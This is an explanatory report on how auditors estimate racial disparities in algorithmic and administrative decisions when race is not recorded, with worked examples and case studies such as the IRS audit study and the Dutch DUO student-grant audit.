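Suppose 30 per cent of the people in the city who share a claimant's surname belong to group B. The claimant lives in a district with 400 of group B's 20,000 claimants (2 per cent) and 600 of group A's 80,000 (0.75 per cent). The auditor multiplies 0.30 by 0.02 for group B, which gives 0.006, and 0.70 by 0.0075 for group A, which gives 0.00525. Dividing 0.006 by the sum of the two results gives a 53 per cent probability that the claimant belongs to group B. This is higher than the estimate from the surname alone (30 per cent) or the district alone (40 per cent), because both are above group B's 20 per cent share of claimants in the city.

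A later version, Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. If 1 per cent of group B and 0.25 per cent of group A have this claimant's first name, the probability that the claimant belongs to group B rises to 82 per cent.

Multiplying the figures in this way assumes that they are independent within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example that a White person called Smith should be no more or less likely than other White people to live in a particular place. The assumption is less likely to hold for broad categories. The American census counts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin as one racial group, but an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than others in that group to live in the eastern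 United States. The assumption also fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

The census figures must also match the people in the audit. They go out of date as people move, and the census undercounts minority groups. Benefit claimants may also differ from their neighbours. If group B made up 20 per cent of a district's residents but 40 per cent of its claimants, using the figures for residents would make claimants' estimated probabilities of belonging to group B too low. McCartan and colleagues recommend using the racial make-up of the audited population where the auditor knows it.

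Despite these problems, researchers have generally found BISG probabilities to be well calibrated, which means that about 70 per cent of people given a 70 per cent chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. An auditor can still miscalculate the disparity, because the result depends heavily on how the auditor combines these probabilities with the decisions.

### Labels and weights

The auditor can set a threshold, give each person the label of any group whose probability exceeds it, and leave everyone else out. The claimant with a 53 per cent chance of belonging to group B would count as a member at a threshold of 50 per cent but would be left out at 80 per cent. Alternatively, the auditor can weight by probability, counting this claimant as 0.53 of a person in group B and 0.47 of a person in group A.

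*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how much assigning each person to a single group can distort the measured gap. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 and 30 per cent, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor labels all applicants by the majority group in their neighbourhood, the gap appears to be 100 points. Weighting applicants by each group's share of their neighbourhood would give the correct figure of 40.

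Weighting works here because race makes no further difference within either neighbourhood. In a second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group over its neighbours. The true gap is 10 points, but labels give 46 and weighting gives about 18. If the lender instead treated the disadvantaged group worse than its neighbours, weighting would understate the gap. This is a serious weakness because auditors particularly want to find such lenders.

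Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million real mortgage applications in which people had reported their race, to compare the estimates with the truth. They inferred race from the applicant's neighbourhood alone. Labels exaggerated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning a label from 50 to 90 per cent made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent. The Black and Hispanic applicants who still receive a label at a high threshold are those in the most segregated neighbourhoods, where approval rates were lower.

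Audits of models have an advantage over audits of human decisions because a model gives the same decision to any two people with identical inputs, whatever their race. Weighting is therefore unbiased if the auditor's probabilities take account of every input the model uses. However, the fraud model uses foreign transfers, and census tables do not show who sends money abroad. Among neighbours with the same surname, members of group B would still be more likely to send money to relatives abroad, so weighting by surname and district would probably understate the gap in flags.

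### How labelling errors change the gap

Suppose the auditor of the fraud model uses the proxy to label each claimant as A or B. The proxy gives the label B to 70 per cent of the members of group B and 5 per cent of the members of group A. Of the 18,000 people it labels as B, 14,000 are in group B and 4,000 are in group A. Overall, the labels are right for 90 per cent of claimants, which sounds accurate enough for an audit.

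The true gap in flag rates is 6 percentage points. The table shows the gap the auditor would measure if the labelling errors were unrelated to flags, and the gap if the model flagged the mislabelled members of group A much more often than the rest of their group.

| | Errors unrelated to flags | Mislabelled A claimants flagged at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 14,000 B claimants labelled B | 1,960 | 1,960 |
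| Flags among 4,000 A claimants labelled B | 320 | 800 |
| **Flag rate for everyone labelled B** | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| Flags among 76,000 A claimants labelled A | 6,080 | 5,600 |
| Flags among 6,000 B claimants labelled A | 840 | 840 |
| **Flag rate for everyone labelled A** | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| **Measured gap** | 4.2 points | 7.5 points |

Labelling errors unrelated to flags shrink the measured gap because each labelled group now contains people from the other. The 4,000 members of group A labelled "B" lower the rate for "B", and the 6,000 members of group B labelled "A" raise the rate for "A".

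The larger gap could have an ordinary cause. Some of the mislabelled people could be members of group A who married into group B families, took their spouse's surname and help to support relatives abroad. If 70 per cent of the 4,000 send money abroad, the model will flag 20 per cent of them. Group A's overall flag rate is still 8 per cent, and the labels are still right for 90 per cent of claimants, but the auditor now overstates the disparity by a quarter. The auditor therefore cannot work out the direction or size of the error from the accuracy of the labels alone.

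Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They matched the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race when they registered, with average car insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they did not vary with driving history or choice of car. They then ignored the reported race and gave each voter the race to which BIFSG assigned the highest probability.

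The method labelled 65 per cent of Black voters and 7 per cent of White voters as Black, rates close to those of the proxy in the fraud example. By reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mixing the groups through wrong labels would alone have reduced this gap to $1.71. But the gap measured with the inferred labels and actual premiums was $3.42, about 29 per cent too large. It was still too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, and each postcode's income, poverty and unemployment.

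The gap grew because BIFSG's errors were related to where people lived. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates in their area, and premiums also vary by postcode. The link was especially strong in this study because the researchers had built the premiums from postcodes. The exaggeration might be smaller for a model that made little use of location, but an auditor would have to check. For Asian and Hispanic voters, BIFSG instead made the raw gaps too small.

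Labels can also make an estimate look more certain than it is, so an auditor who has probabilities should keep them. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) reports a simulation in which replacing probabilities with the most likely label made the margin of error 39 per cent narrower than the correct one. The resulting range contained the true value only 1 per cent of the time. A larger sample would not have helped, because it narrows the range without moving it towards the true value. Kurbucz also cites research on a commercial file of North Carolina voters that undercounted Black voters by 28.2 points, 11.9 of which came from using labels.

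### The range of disparities the data allow

An auditor could report the full range of disparities consistent with the data, without assuming how race and flags are related. This is called partial identification. In the claimant's district, 400 of the 1,000 claimants belong to group B and the other 600 to group A. Suppose the model flagged 120 people there, and the auditor does not know which group any of them belongs to. If all 120 belong to group B, its flag rate is 30 per cent and group A's is zero. If all 120 belong to group A, its flag rate is 20 per cent and group B's is zero. The gap therefore lies somewhere between 30 points against group B and 20 points against group A.

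*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that when one set of records contains the decisions and another contains race, the exact disparity can almost never be determined from the two sets. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve this. Any single figure for the disparity then depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

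The range narrows if the proxy predicts race better. Suppose the auditor divides claimants by surname as well as district, and one subset has 1,000 people, 950 of them in group B. If the model flagged 120 people in this subset, at least 70 must belong to group B, because only 50 people in the subset do not. Group B's flag rate in this subset must then be between 7.4 and 12.6 per cent. The range also narrows if the proxy predicts the decision, and it shrinks to a single value if everyone with the same proxy values gets the same result.

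Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies. The ranges contained the true gaps in approval, but they were wide and all included zero, so an auditor with only these data could not have said which race the lenders favoured. Adding income to county made almost no difference.

The researchers got a more useful result from an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Because genetic information was a strong proxy for both race and dose, they could show, without knowing any patient's race, that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. The method can therefore prove a disparity, but surnames and addresses will often be too weak as proxies for it to do so.

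Reporting a wide range, though frustrating for an auditor, is better than reporting a gap of 4.2 points when the same records are consistent with a gap in either direction.

### Correcting the estimate with surnames

More precise estimates require an assumption about how names, race and decisions are related. Suppose an auditor compares two equally large sets of claimants in one district. In the first set, whose surnames are common in group B, 80 per cent of people belong to that group and the model flags 12.8 per cent. In the second, 10 per cent belong to group B and the model flags 8.6 per cent. The share of group B differs by 70 percentage points and the flag rate by 4.2, so going from no members of group B to all members should raise the flag rate by 6 points. This gives the true rates of 8 per cent for everyone else and 14 per cent for group B. Weighting each person by their probability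 of belonging to each group would give a gap of only about 3 points.

McCartan and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which starts from BISG probabilities. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded traits. In their example, it assumes that White voters called Smith are as likely to be Democrats as White voters called Thomas in the same area. Weighting makes a much less plausible assumption, that a Black Smith and a White Smith in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats.

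A test of BIRDiE used North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The usual estimate from BISG probabilities was 24.1, and BIRDiE's was 48.5. Party registration is a favourable test for BIRDiE because names have little direct effect on it.

The assumption fails if someone uses the name to make the decision, such as an employer who rejects applicants with certain surnames or a political campaign that chooses which voters to contact by surname. It also fails if surnames reveal differences within a racial group that affect the outcome, such as country of origin. In the fraud example, recently arrived families in group B may have more distinctive surnames and also send more money abroad. The model would then flag people with those surnames more often than other members of group B, and the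 correction could overstate the gap. McCartan and colleagues offer ways to adjust for such patterns, but these adjustments require more information about names and specific ethnic groups.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The most persuasive use of inferred race so far is a study of a government system similar to the city's. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. The study covered about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014.

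The researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting taxpayers by their probability of being Black gave the lower figure, and measuring how steeply the audit rate rose with that probability gave the higher one, much as in the example with two sets of surnames. The true gap lies between the two figures if Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same probability, and if, among people of the same race, those with a higher probability are audited more. The researchers checked both conditions by matching some of the returns to official records in which people had stated their race.

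The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large because the IRS audited only 0.54 per cent of all returns. Without the two conditions, the researchers could not have determined even which group the IRS audited at a higher rate. They report that the more cautious ranges of Kallus and colleagues were consistent with a disparity in either direction. The researchers had evidence for the conditions, but most auditors who use BISG lack such evidence.

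Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. The IRS audits these claimants more often than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This can explain only part of the disparity, because the IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The gap remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

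The researchers traced much of the remaining gap to the IRS's main programme for these claimants, which was designed to detect overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, which leads to overclaimed credits. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The researchers used about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate a system that looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind. It would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants.

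It also matters whether the IRS can justify its choice of target. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that an audit of an EITC recipient takes only five hours on average, and that improper payments rose from 24 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2022, though many of these claims are honest mistakes about complicated rules. The IRS can therefore show a legitimate aim and a low cost. The alternative would find more unpaid tax but cost more per audit, so an agency with a fixed budget might have to audit fewer people. That is a real difficulty, but it does not explain why the IRS should concentrate on claimants whose refunds it usually freezes during an audit and who can least afford to wait.

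An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. In May the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. In September he announced that the agency would change how it selects EITC returns for audit and substantially cut audits by letter for such credits.

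### Ally Bank and the insurance rules

American regulators had already used inferred race to enforce the law. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice took action against Ally, a large car lender, for charging minority borrowers more. Ally had to pay $98 million, including $80 million to borrowers. The government relied on BISG to infer the borrowers' race because Ally could not lawfully have asked them for it. Similar cases followed against Fifth Third Bank and the finance companies of Honda and Toyota.

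The critics included Republican staff of a congressional committee, who called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report. A study for a lenders' association had tested BISG on mortgages, where applicants report their race, and found that it overestimated disparities. Another researcher later found the same. Xin and colleagues note that more recent work has found errors in both directions, so the method can also conceal discrimination. The critics were right to question the size of Ally's disparity, but an overestimate doesn't mean there was no disparity.

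It is harder for a regulator to decide whom to compensate. In the fraud example, 22 per cent of the people labelled as group B belong to group A. An auditor could allow for those errors when estimating a gap across the city. But if the city used the labels to send out compensation, it would pay some people in group A and miss 30 per cent of group B. It would do better to repay everyone whose payments it had wrongly stopped, which it could do without needing to know anyone's ethnicity.

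The bureau is unlikely to bring another case like Ally's now that it has stopped using disparate impact in lending. State insurance regulators have taken more interest in the method. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and makes them responsible for testing their systems. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft test for life insurers. Each year, an insurer would infer applicants' race with BIFSG and look for differences in approvals and premiums after adjusting for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If a difference was statistically significant and above a set size, the insurer would have to find out which data had contributed to it.

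Life insurers objected that the draft was too prescriptive. In June 2024 their trade association proposed a version that would let companies choose more of the details, including other methods of inferring race. It would also compare only people with similar model results, which would make the test a much weaker measure of effect. The Convention's effects test concerns what people actually pay. If an insurer set premiums entirely by a model's score, people with the same score would pay the same premium, so the proposed test would show no disparity even if the model gave one race much worse scores.

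Colorado's testing rule was still a draft in March 2026, when Xin and colleagues published their study. Their results raise concerns about its design, because the draft relies on the kind of comparison that wrong labels distorted in North Carolina. New York took a looser approach in July 2024. Its regulator encourages insurers to test for disproportionate effects and lets them infer race by "accepted statistical methodologies", but does not prescribe one. Insurers can therefore use better methods, but they can also choose whichever method makes their disparities look smallest.

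### Whether inferred race is good enough evidence

The International Court of Justice has never had to assess a disparity measured with inferred race, but its demand for "convincing" evidence or "reliable and significant" statistics does not rule one out. In the Crimea case, the Court also said that the standard of proof can vary with the gravity of the allegation. A claim that a state deliberately persecuted a minority may therefore need stronger proof than a claim that a benefits office failed to notice a faulty model.

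A gap calculated from labels alone would probably not be reliable enough. It might be statistically significant, but Kurbucz's simulation shows that significance can mean little when the labels are wrong. The other side could also get a different gap by changing the threshold. An auditor would have a stronger case with a range for the gap that excludes zero, a stated assumption behind that range, and a check of the assumption against data on people whose race is known.

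The tax study has all of these and also fits some of the Court's other preferences. The Court treats evidence from a single source with caution and gives particular attention to reliable evidence in which people acknowledge facts unfavourable to the state they represent. Two of the study's eight authors worked for the IRS and the Treasury, although the study does not represent the views of either, and the head of the IRS acknowledged that there may be a disparity. An outside group that ran BISG on leaked records from the city would have a harder time convincing a court, even if its calculations were just as accurate.

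The duty to co-operate over evidence also applies here. If the city refused to let an auditor test the proxy on a sample of claimants who had agreed to state their ethnicity, its later objection that the proxy was untested would be weak.

### Identity and perception

Even a perfectly calibrated probability predicts only how people would describe themselves on a census form. The Committee's General Recommendation 8 (1990) says that identification with a racial or ethnic group should rest on self-identification unless there is a justification not to. The Court describes origin as a bond to a group at birth. Under either definition, a person does not belong to group B just because a formula rates their surname as typical of the group.

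This objection is not decisive when an auditor is estimating rates across a city. The auditor does not have to tell any claimant that they belong to group B, and researchers still use self-reported race as the standard for judging the estimates. The objection is much stronger if an official puts the label in a person's file, because other officials may then treat a guess as a fact.

In other cases, how someone else sees the person matters more. Suppose a caseworker distrusts surnames common in group B and delays the claim of a woman from group A who took her husband's group B surname. The caseworker is acting on the ethnic origin they think she has. European law can protect people in a related position. The shopkeeper who brought the *CHEZ* case about electricity meters was not Roma, but she could rely on the Race Equality Directive because the company's policy also disadvantaged her as a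 resident of the Roma district. The Convention's words "based on" leave room for a similar reading, though the Court has not adopted one.

A name may be a better measure than self-reported race in such a case, because it is what the caseworker saw. McCartan and colleagues make a related statistical point about a manager who reviews job applications on paper and knows applicants' race only through clues such as names and addresses. Weighting gives an accurate estimate if the auditor's probabilities take into account everything the manager saw. The fraud model is not given names, so its auditor needs to know who actually belongs to group B, and a surname is only a substitute for that information.

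Inferred race is least accurate for small groups. In the North Carolina data, the category "Others" included American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of more than one race. BIFSG labelled only 13 per cent of these people correctly and labelled 41 per cent as White. An audit that relied on those labels could easily miss discrimination against American Indians, whom the Convention protects as fully as any larger group.

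## Auditing when race is not recorded

Estimating race from names and addresses works only where a census or similar source links names and places to racial groups. Many countries have no such source, and even a good estimate can't cover people who never appear in the deployer's files. An auditor who finds no racial data should first find out why, because the best remedy depends on the reason.

### Four ways a group can be missing

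In the simplest case, the city has never asked claimants their ethnicity. They know it, and another public body may already have relevant records, so the obstacles to getting the data are legal and practical.

Some groups have no official category. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study of Dutch student grants by a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, could not examine the grandchildren of migrants. The national statistics office classifies people by where they and their parents were born, so a student whose grandparents came from Morocco counts as Dutch. Caste is even harder to audit because European registers rarely record it, although the Committee treats it as a form of descent (General Recommendation 29, 2002), which the Convention protects. Better access to official files would not help here, so an auditor would have to ask people directly.

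A group can also be too small to measure. Suppose 50 of the city's claimants belong to a small Roma community and the fraud model flags seven of them, or 14 per cent, the same rate as for group B. Even if the model flagged members of the community at group A's rate, chance would produce seven or more flags about one time in ten. Records from more years or from other cities would help, as would reading the seven files, which might show that every flag had the same cause.

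The hardest people to find are those who gave up or whom officials turned away before the model could score them. Suppose word spreads in group B that sending money abroad leads to a stopped payment, and half of the 8,000 people who send money stop claiming. The model still flags 26 per cent of the remaining 4,000 and 6 per cent of the 12,000 who send no money, so group B's flag rate falls from 14 to 11 per cent. An auditor who looked only at flags would record an improvement, although the model has not changed and 4,000 people have lost their benefit. To notice the loss, the auditor has to compare the people who claim with the people who are entitled to claim.

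### Laws that limit racial data

In the European Union, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, statistics and research with a basis in law, and laws that serve a substantial public interest. The GDPR therefore does not forbid the use of ethnic data outright, though many organisations behave as if it did.

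A benefits office would have difficulty relying on the consent exception, because consent must be freely given and a claimant who depends on the city for rent money may not feel free to refuse. A national law can solve this. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act expressly lets organisations process ethnic data to monitor equality. If the city has no such law to rely on, the obstacle comes at least as much from the legislature's failure to pass one as from the GDPR.

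Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use racial data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the racial data and delete it afterwards. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, point to continuing legal uncertainty about how the Act and the GDPR fit together.

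The permission has two other gaps. It covers the company that built the fraud model, but not the city that uses it. It also doesn't supply the data, so a developer with no record of anyone's ethnicity still has to get that information from someone. As part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace Article 10(5) with a broader permission that would include deployers and systems that are not high-risk. An auditor in the EU should check which text is in force before relying on either version.

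In 2007, France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data, such as a person's birthplace or earlier nationality, but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. A French auditor can therefore compare claimants by where their parents were born, but this would group a Black claimant whose family has lived in Paris for generations with the majority.

The American ban on asking most borrowers about race is narrower, and the same rules let a lender collect the information for a "self-test" of its own compliance. The ban is meant to prevent lenders from using race, which made good sense when a loan officer decided each application by hand. It protects borrowers much less from a model that picks up the same information from other inputs, as the city's model does.

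### Why UN bodies want the data, and why people may refuse

The Committee has long asked states for ethnic data. In its reporting guidelines, it acknowledges that some governments leave race out of the census for fear of deepening divisions. It still asks them to report on mother tongues or other signs of ethnic diversity, along with any findings from social surveys. In General Recommendation 24 (1999), the Committee also criticised states that recognise some ethnic groups and disregard others, which leaves the disregarded groups without an official category.

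Ashwini K.P. argues that persistent gaps in data broken down by race and ethnicity make systemic racism harder to recognise. The Council of Europe encourages its members to review their rules on collecting equality data, while respecting privacy.

People whose data is collected have good reasons to be wary. Ashwini K.P. warns that a breach of privacy can expose racially marginalised groups to ostracism, discrimination or physical danger, and that organisations have passed data from health apps to law enforcement without consent. In the Netherlands, population registers recorded religion before the German occupation, and the occupiers used them to find Jews for deportation.

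The Committee's preference for self-identification gives people some protection, because they can decline to answer. It also leaves gaps in the data, probably larger ones for the groups with most reason to distrust the state. But most of the danger comes from a file that links names to ethnicities. An audit needs only totals for each group, and a statistics office can supply those without showing the city anyone's ethnicity.

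### The audit of Dutch student grants

The best worked example of such an audit concerns DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a simple formula to decide whom to check. According to Holstege and colleagues, the formula gave more points to students in vocational education, younger students and those registered close to their parents' address. Staff then reviewed the resulting list and chose students for a contractor to visit at home. If DUO concluded that a student lived with their parents, it demanded the money back and could add a fine.

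Suspicion began with lawyers, whom journalists asked in 2023 about the students they had defended against DUO. Of the 376 students counted, 367 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit. The figure is striking but weak evidence, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who pay. The International Court of Justice does not accept press articles as proof of a fact, though it lets them corroborate other evidence.

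DUO could not check the claim from its own files. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that DUO did not collect data on students' origin because of the GDPR. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that early findings rested on surnames and estimates. The accounting firm PwC, working for the education ministry, compared neighbourhoods instead and found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in areas with many residents of migrant background more often than their risk scores would predict. The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before anyone had figures on students' own backgrounds.

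Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied those figures in May. DUO sent it each student's citizen service number, the three inputs to the formula, and what happened at each stage. The office matched the service numbers to its own data on where students and their parents were born, then returned tables covering 1,401 groups of students. It rounded counts to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten. The audit covered more than 300,000 students without the auditors seeing any individual's origin.

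In 2014, 22 per cent of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background. The formula rated them high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a visit 6.2 times as often. Among students whom the formula had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected for a visit. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the formula had rated the students, so an audit of the formula alone would have missed it.

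Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that the working instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student housing from home visits, but it did not investigate the cause. Its figures for 2014 make it possible to compare the visits themselves:

| | Non-European background | All other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients | 54,700 | 193,950 |
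| Home visits | 1,780 | 1,030 |
| Visits that found no misuse | 710 | 860 |
| Visits that found misuse | 1,070 | 170 |
| Share of visits that found misuse | 60% | 17% |

Students with a non-European background were about three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong, which is the clearest evidence of harm to people who had followed the rules. The last row is harder to interpret. Algorithm Audit attributes the many findings of misuse in this group largely to excessive checks. Extra checks can explain a larger number of findings, but not why a larger share of visits ended in one. Staff may have had stronger clues for selecting these students, inspectors may have been readier to conclude that they were cheating, or misuse may have been more common among them. Random checks could have distinguished between these possibilities, but DUO's random samples were too small, and the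 rest of the data cannot be used to do so.

The random samples did help show whether the criteria were justified. The education minister told parliament in a letter that age and type of education had too little predictive value to be suitable or necessary as criteria (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2024). Distance from the parents' home had some value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO had used the formula for more than a decade without properly evaluating it.

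The true disparity may be larger than the audit found. The tables count the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so if DUO also checked them more often, including them raised the comparison group's rate of checks.

### What followed for the students

In October 2024 a Dutch district court refused to let DUO use evidence from a home visit, because the agency had selected the student through a discriminatory process. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. The minister expected other courts to do the same and announced in November that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand it had imposed through this process between 2012 and June 2023. The reversal affected about 10,000 students. DataGuidance reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had no objective justification for the distinctions it made, and so no valid legal basis for processing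 the data.

The state later accepted liability for further harm. In Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter of 2 April, the minister announced an offer of 500 euros to each of about 12,000 people who had received only a visit. About 10,000 people whom DUO had also fined or ordered to repay could accept 2,000 euros plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. The minister expected the scheme to cost 80 million euros, around half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030.

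Students do not have to prove their ethnic origin to receive the money. The scheme therefore compensates some students of Dutch origin and, as the minister acknowledged, some who had cheated. The alternative would have been to ask 22,000 people about their ancestry and then reopen cases for which no usable evidence remained.

This kind of linkage can prove a disparity at each stage of a process, with little risk to the people in the data. It requires a population register and a common identification number, which many countries lack, and an agency willing to hand over its records. In this case, almost a year passed between the first news reports and the tables.

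### Searching for bias without data on origin

Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the statistics office. Their tool sorts people into clusters by characteristics other than ethnicity, repeatedly splitting the cluster in which the outcome varies most. It then uses records it has set aside to check whether a cluster's outcomes differ from everyone else's by more than chance would explain.

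The tool sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. The formula had rated 50 per cent of students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 19 and 3 per cent in the others. Students in the high-risk cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers then used the statistics office's tables to estimate that 41 per cent of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17 and 10 per cent of the other two.

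The match is encouraging, but the test was easy because the researchers built the clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO's formula used. A formula that adds points for vocational education will rate vocational students as riskier. The important finding, that these students disproportionately had migrant backgrounds, came from the official tables. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself. An auditor can use it to decide which groups to ask a statistics office about. It would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can see in advance which combinations lead to a flag.

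### Surveys, split answers and testers

If no register exists, the city could ask claimants their ethnicity in a voluntary survey. A survey can cover groups that have no official category, because people can describe themselves in their own words. The main risk is that the people harmed by the model are the least willing to answer.

Suppose only 20 per cent of the flagged members of group B reply, because they no longer trust the city, while 40 per cent of all other claimants do. The survey would then include 7,440 people from group B, 560 of them flagged (7.5 per cent). Group A's rate would still be 8 per cent, so the disparity would seem to have disappeared. The city knows that flagged claimants replied less often and could give their answers more weight, but the adjusted rates, 8.8 per cent for group B and 9.3 per cent for group A, would still hide the disparity, because the correction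 assumes that flagged people in both groups were equally likely to reply.

It would be better to ask everyone when they first claim, before the model scores them. Some people would still decline, but being flagged could not be the reason.

Claimants might also answer more readily if the city could not see their answers. A charity or university could hold the answers, or each claimant could split their answer between the city and one of these organisations so that neither knew it. Suppose group B is coded as 1 and group A as 0. Each claimant splits their code into two numbers that add up to it. A member of group B might send 734 to the city and −733 to a charity. The city gives the charity the reference numbers of everyone the model flagged, and each organisation adds up the split numbers it holds for those people. The sum of the two totals is the number of flagged people in group B.

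This is a simple form of secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a result from data that no participant can see in full. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so no one can infer the answer from the size of a number. Privacy fails if the city and the charity combine their numbers for an individual. It also fails if someone requests a total for 500 people and then for 499 of them, since the difference reveals the last person's group. A minimum group size reduces that risk, but it also hides small minorities from the audit.

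The method can prove what an ordinary survey can, but no more. If flagged claimants refuse to answer or lie, the encrypted total will be wrong, just as a survey's total would be.

Paired testing, the method behind the name-swap experiments, needs no data about real claimants. It can prove different treatment, but not a gap that comes from foreign transfers. It is particularly useful here because it can test what happens before someone files a claim. An equality body could send people from both groups, with the same circumstances, to ask city staff how to apply. If staff discouraged only those from group B, this would be evidence about people who don't appear in any file, though it would not show how many had given up.

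Outside testers may need legal authority to submit fictitious benefit claims, since making a false claim can be an offence. The Council of Europe recommends that states consider giving equality bodies a right to obtain information about AI systems and to test them.

### Questionnaires in place of official figures

*D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007) is the leading European judgment on proving discrimination where official statistics do not exist. Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava had attended special schools for pupils with learning difficulties, which taught a reduced curriculum. The state did not record pupils' ethnicity, so the applicants sent questionnaires to the heads of the city's schools.

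According to the replies, 56 per cent of the 1,360 pupils in special schools were Roma. Half of all Roma pupils attended such schools, compared with 1.8 per cent of other pupils, so a Roma child was about 27 times as likely to be in one. The government objected that the figures reflected the head teachers' personal opinions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but noted that the government had offered nothing better and that its own reports and those of international monitors confirmed the trend.

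The European court held that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination if, after critical examination, they appear "reliable and significant", a phrase the International Court of Justice also used in 2024. The Czech government then had to show that the difference came from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin. It relied on psychological tests and the parents' consent. The court doubted that the tests took account of Roma children's circumstances, and held that parents could not waive their children's right not to suffer discrimination. It found a violation by 13 votes to 4, without examining each child's case separately.

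Crude data were good enough because the gap was very large. Even if a third of the special-school pupils whom the heads counted as Roma were not Roma, a Roma child would still have been about 16 times as likely to attend a special school. The city's gap between 14 and 8 per cent would be much less reliable if caseworkers had to guess who belonged to group B. Their guesses would also conflict with the Committee's preference for self-identification. The International Court of Justice, for its part, is cautious about evidence prepared specially for a case, as such questionnaires would be.

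### Shifting the burden of proof

The Czech case also shows that shifting the burden of proof can determine who loses when evidence is missing, even though it adds no information about what happened. A city can benefit from not knowing its model's effects if claimants bear the burden throughout. But if the burden shifts to the city once claimants have raised a reasonable suspicion, the city risks losing because it doesn't know, and so has a reason to commission an audit.

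EU law has a modest version of this for claimants who cannot see the evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a woman of Russian origin had applied twice for a job with a German company and was not interviewed. The European Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn who had been hired, but that a court could consider the company's refusal to give her any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

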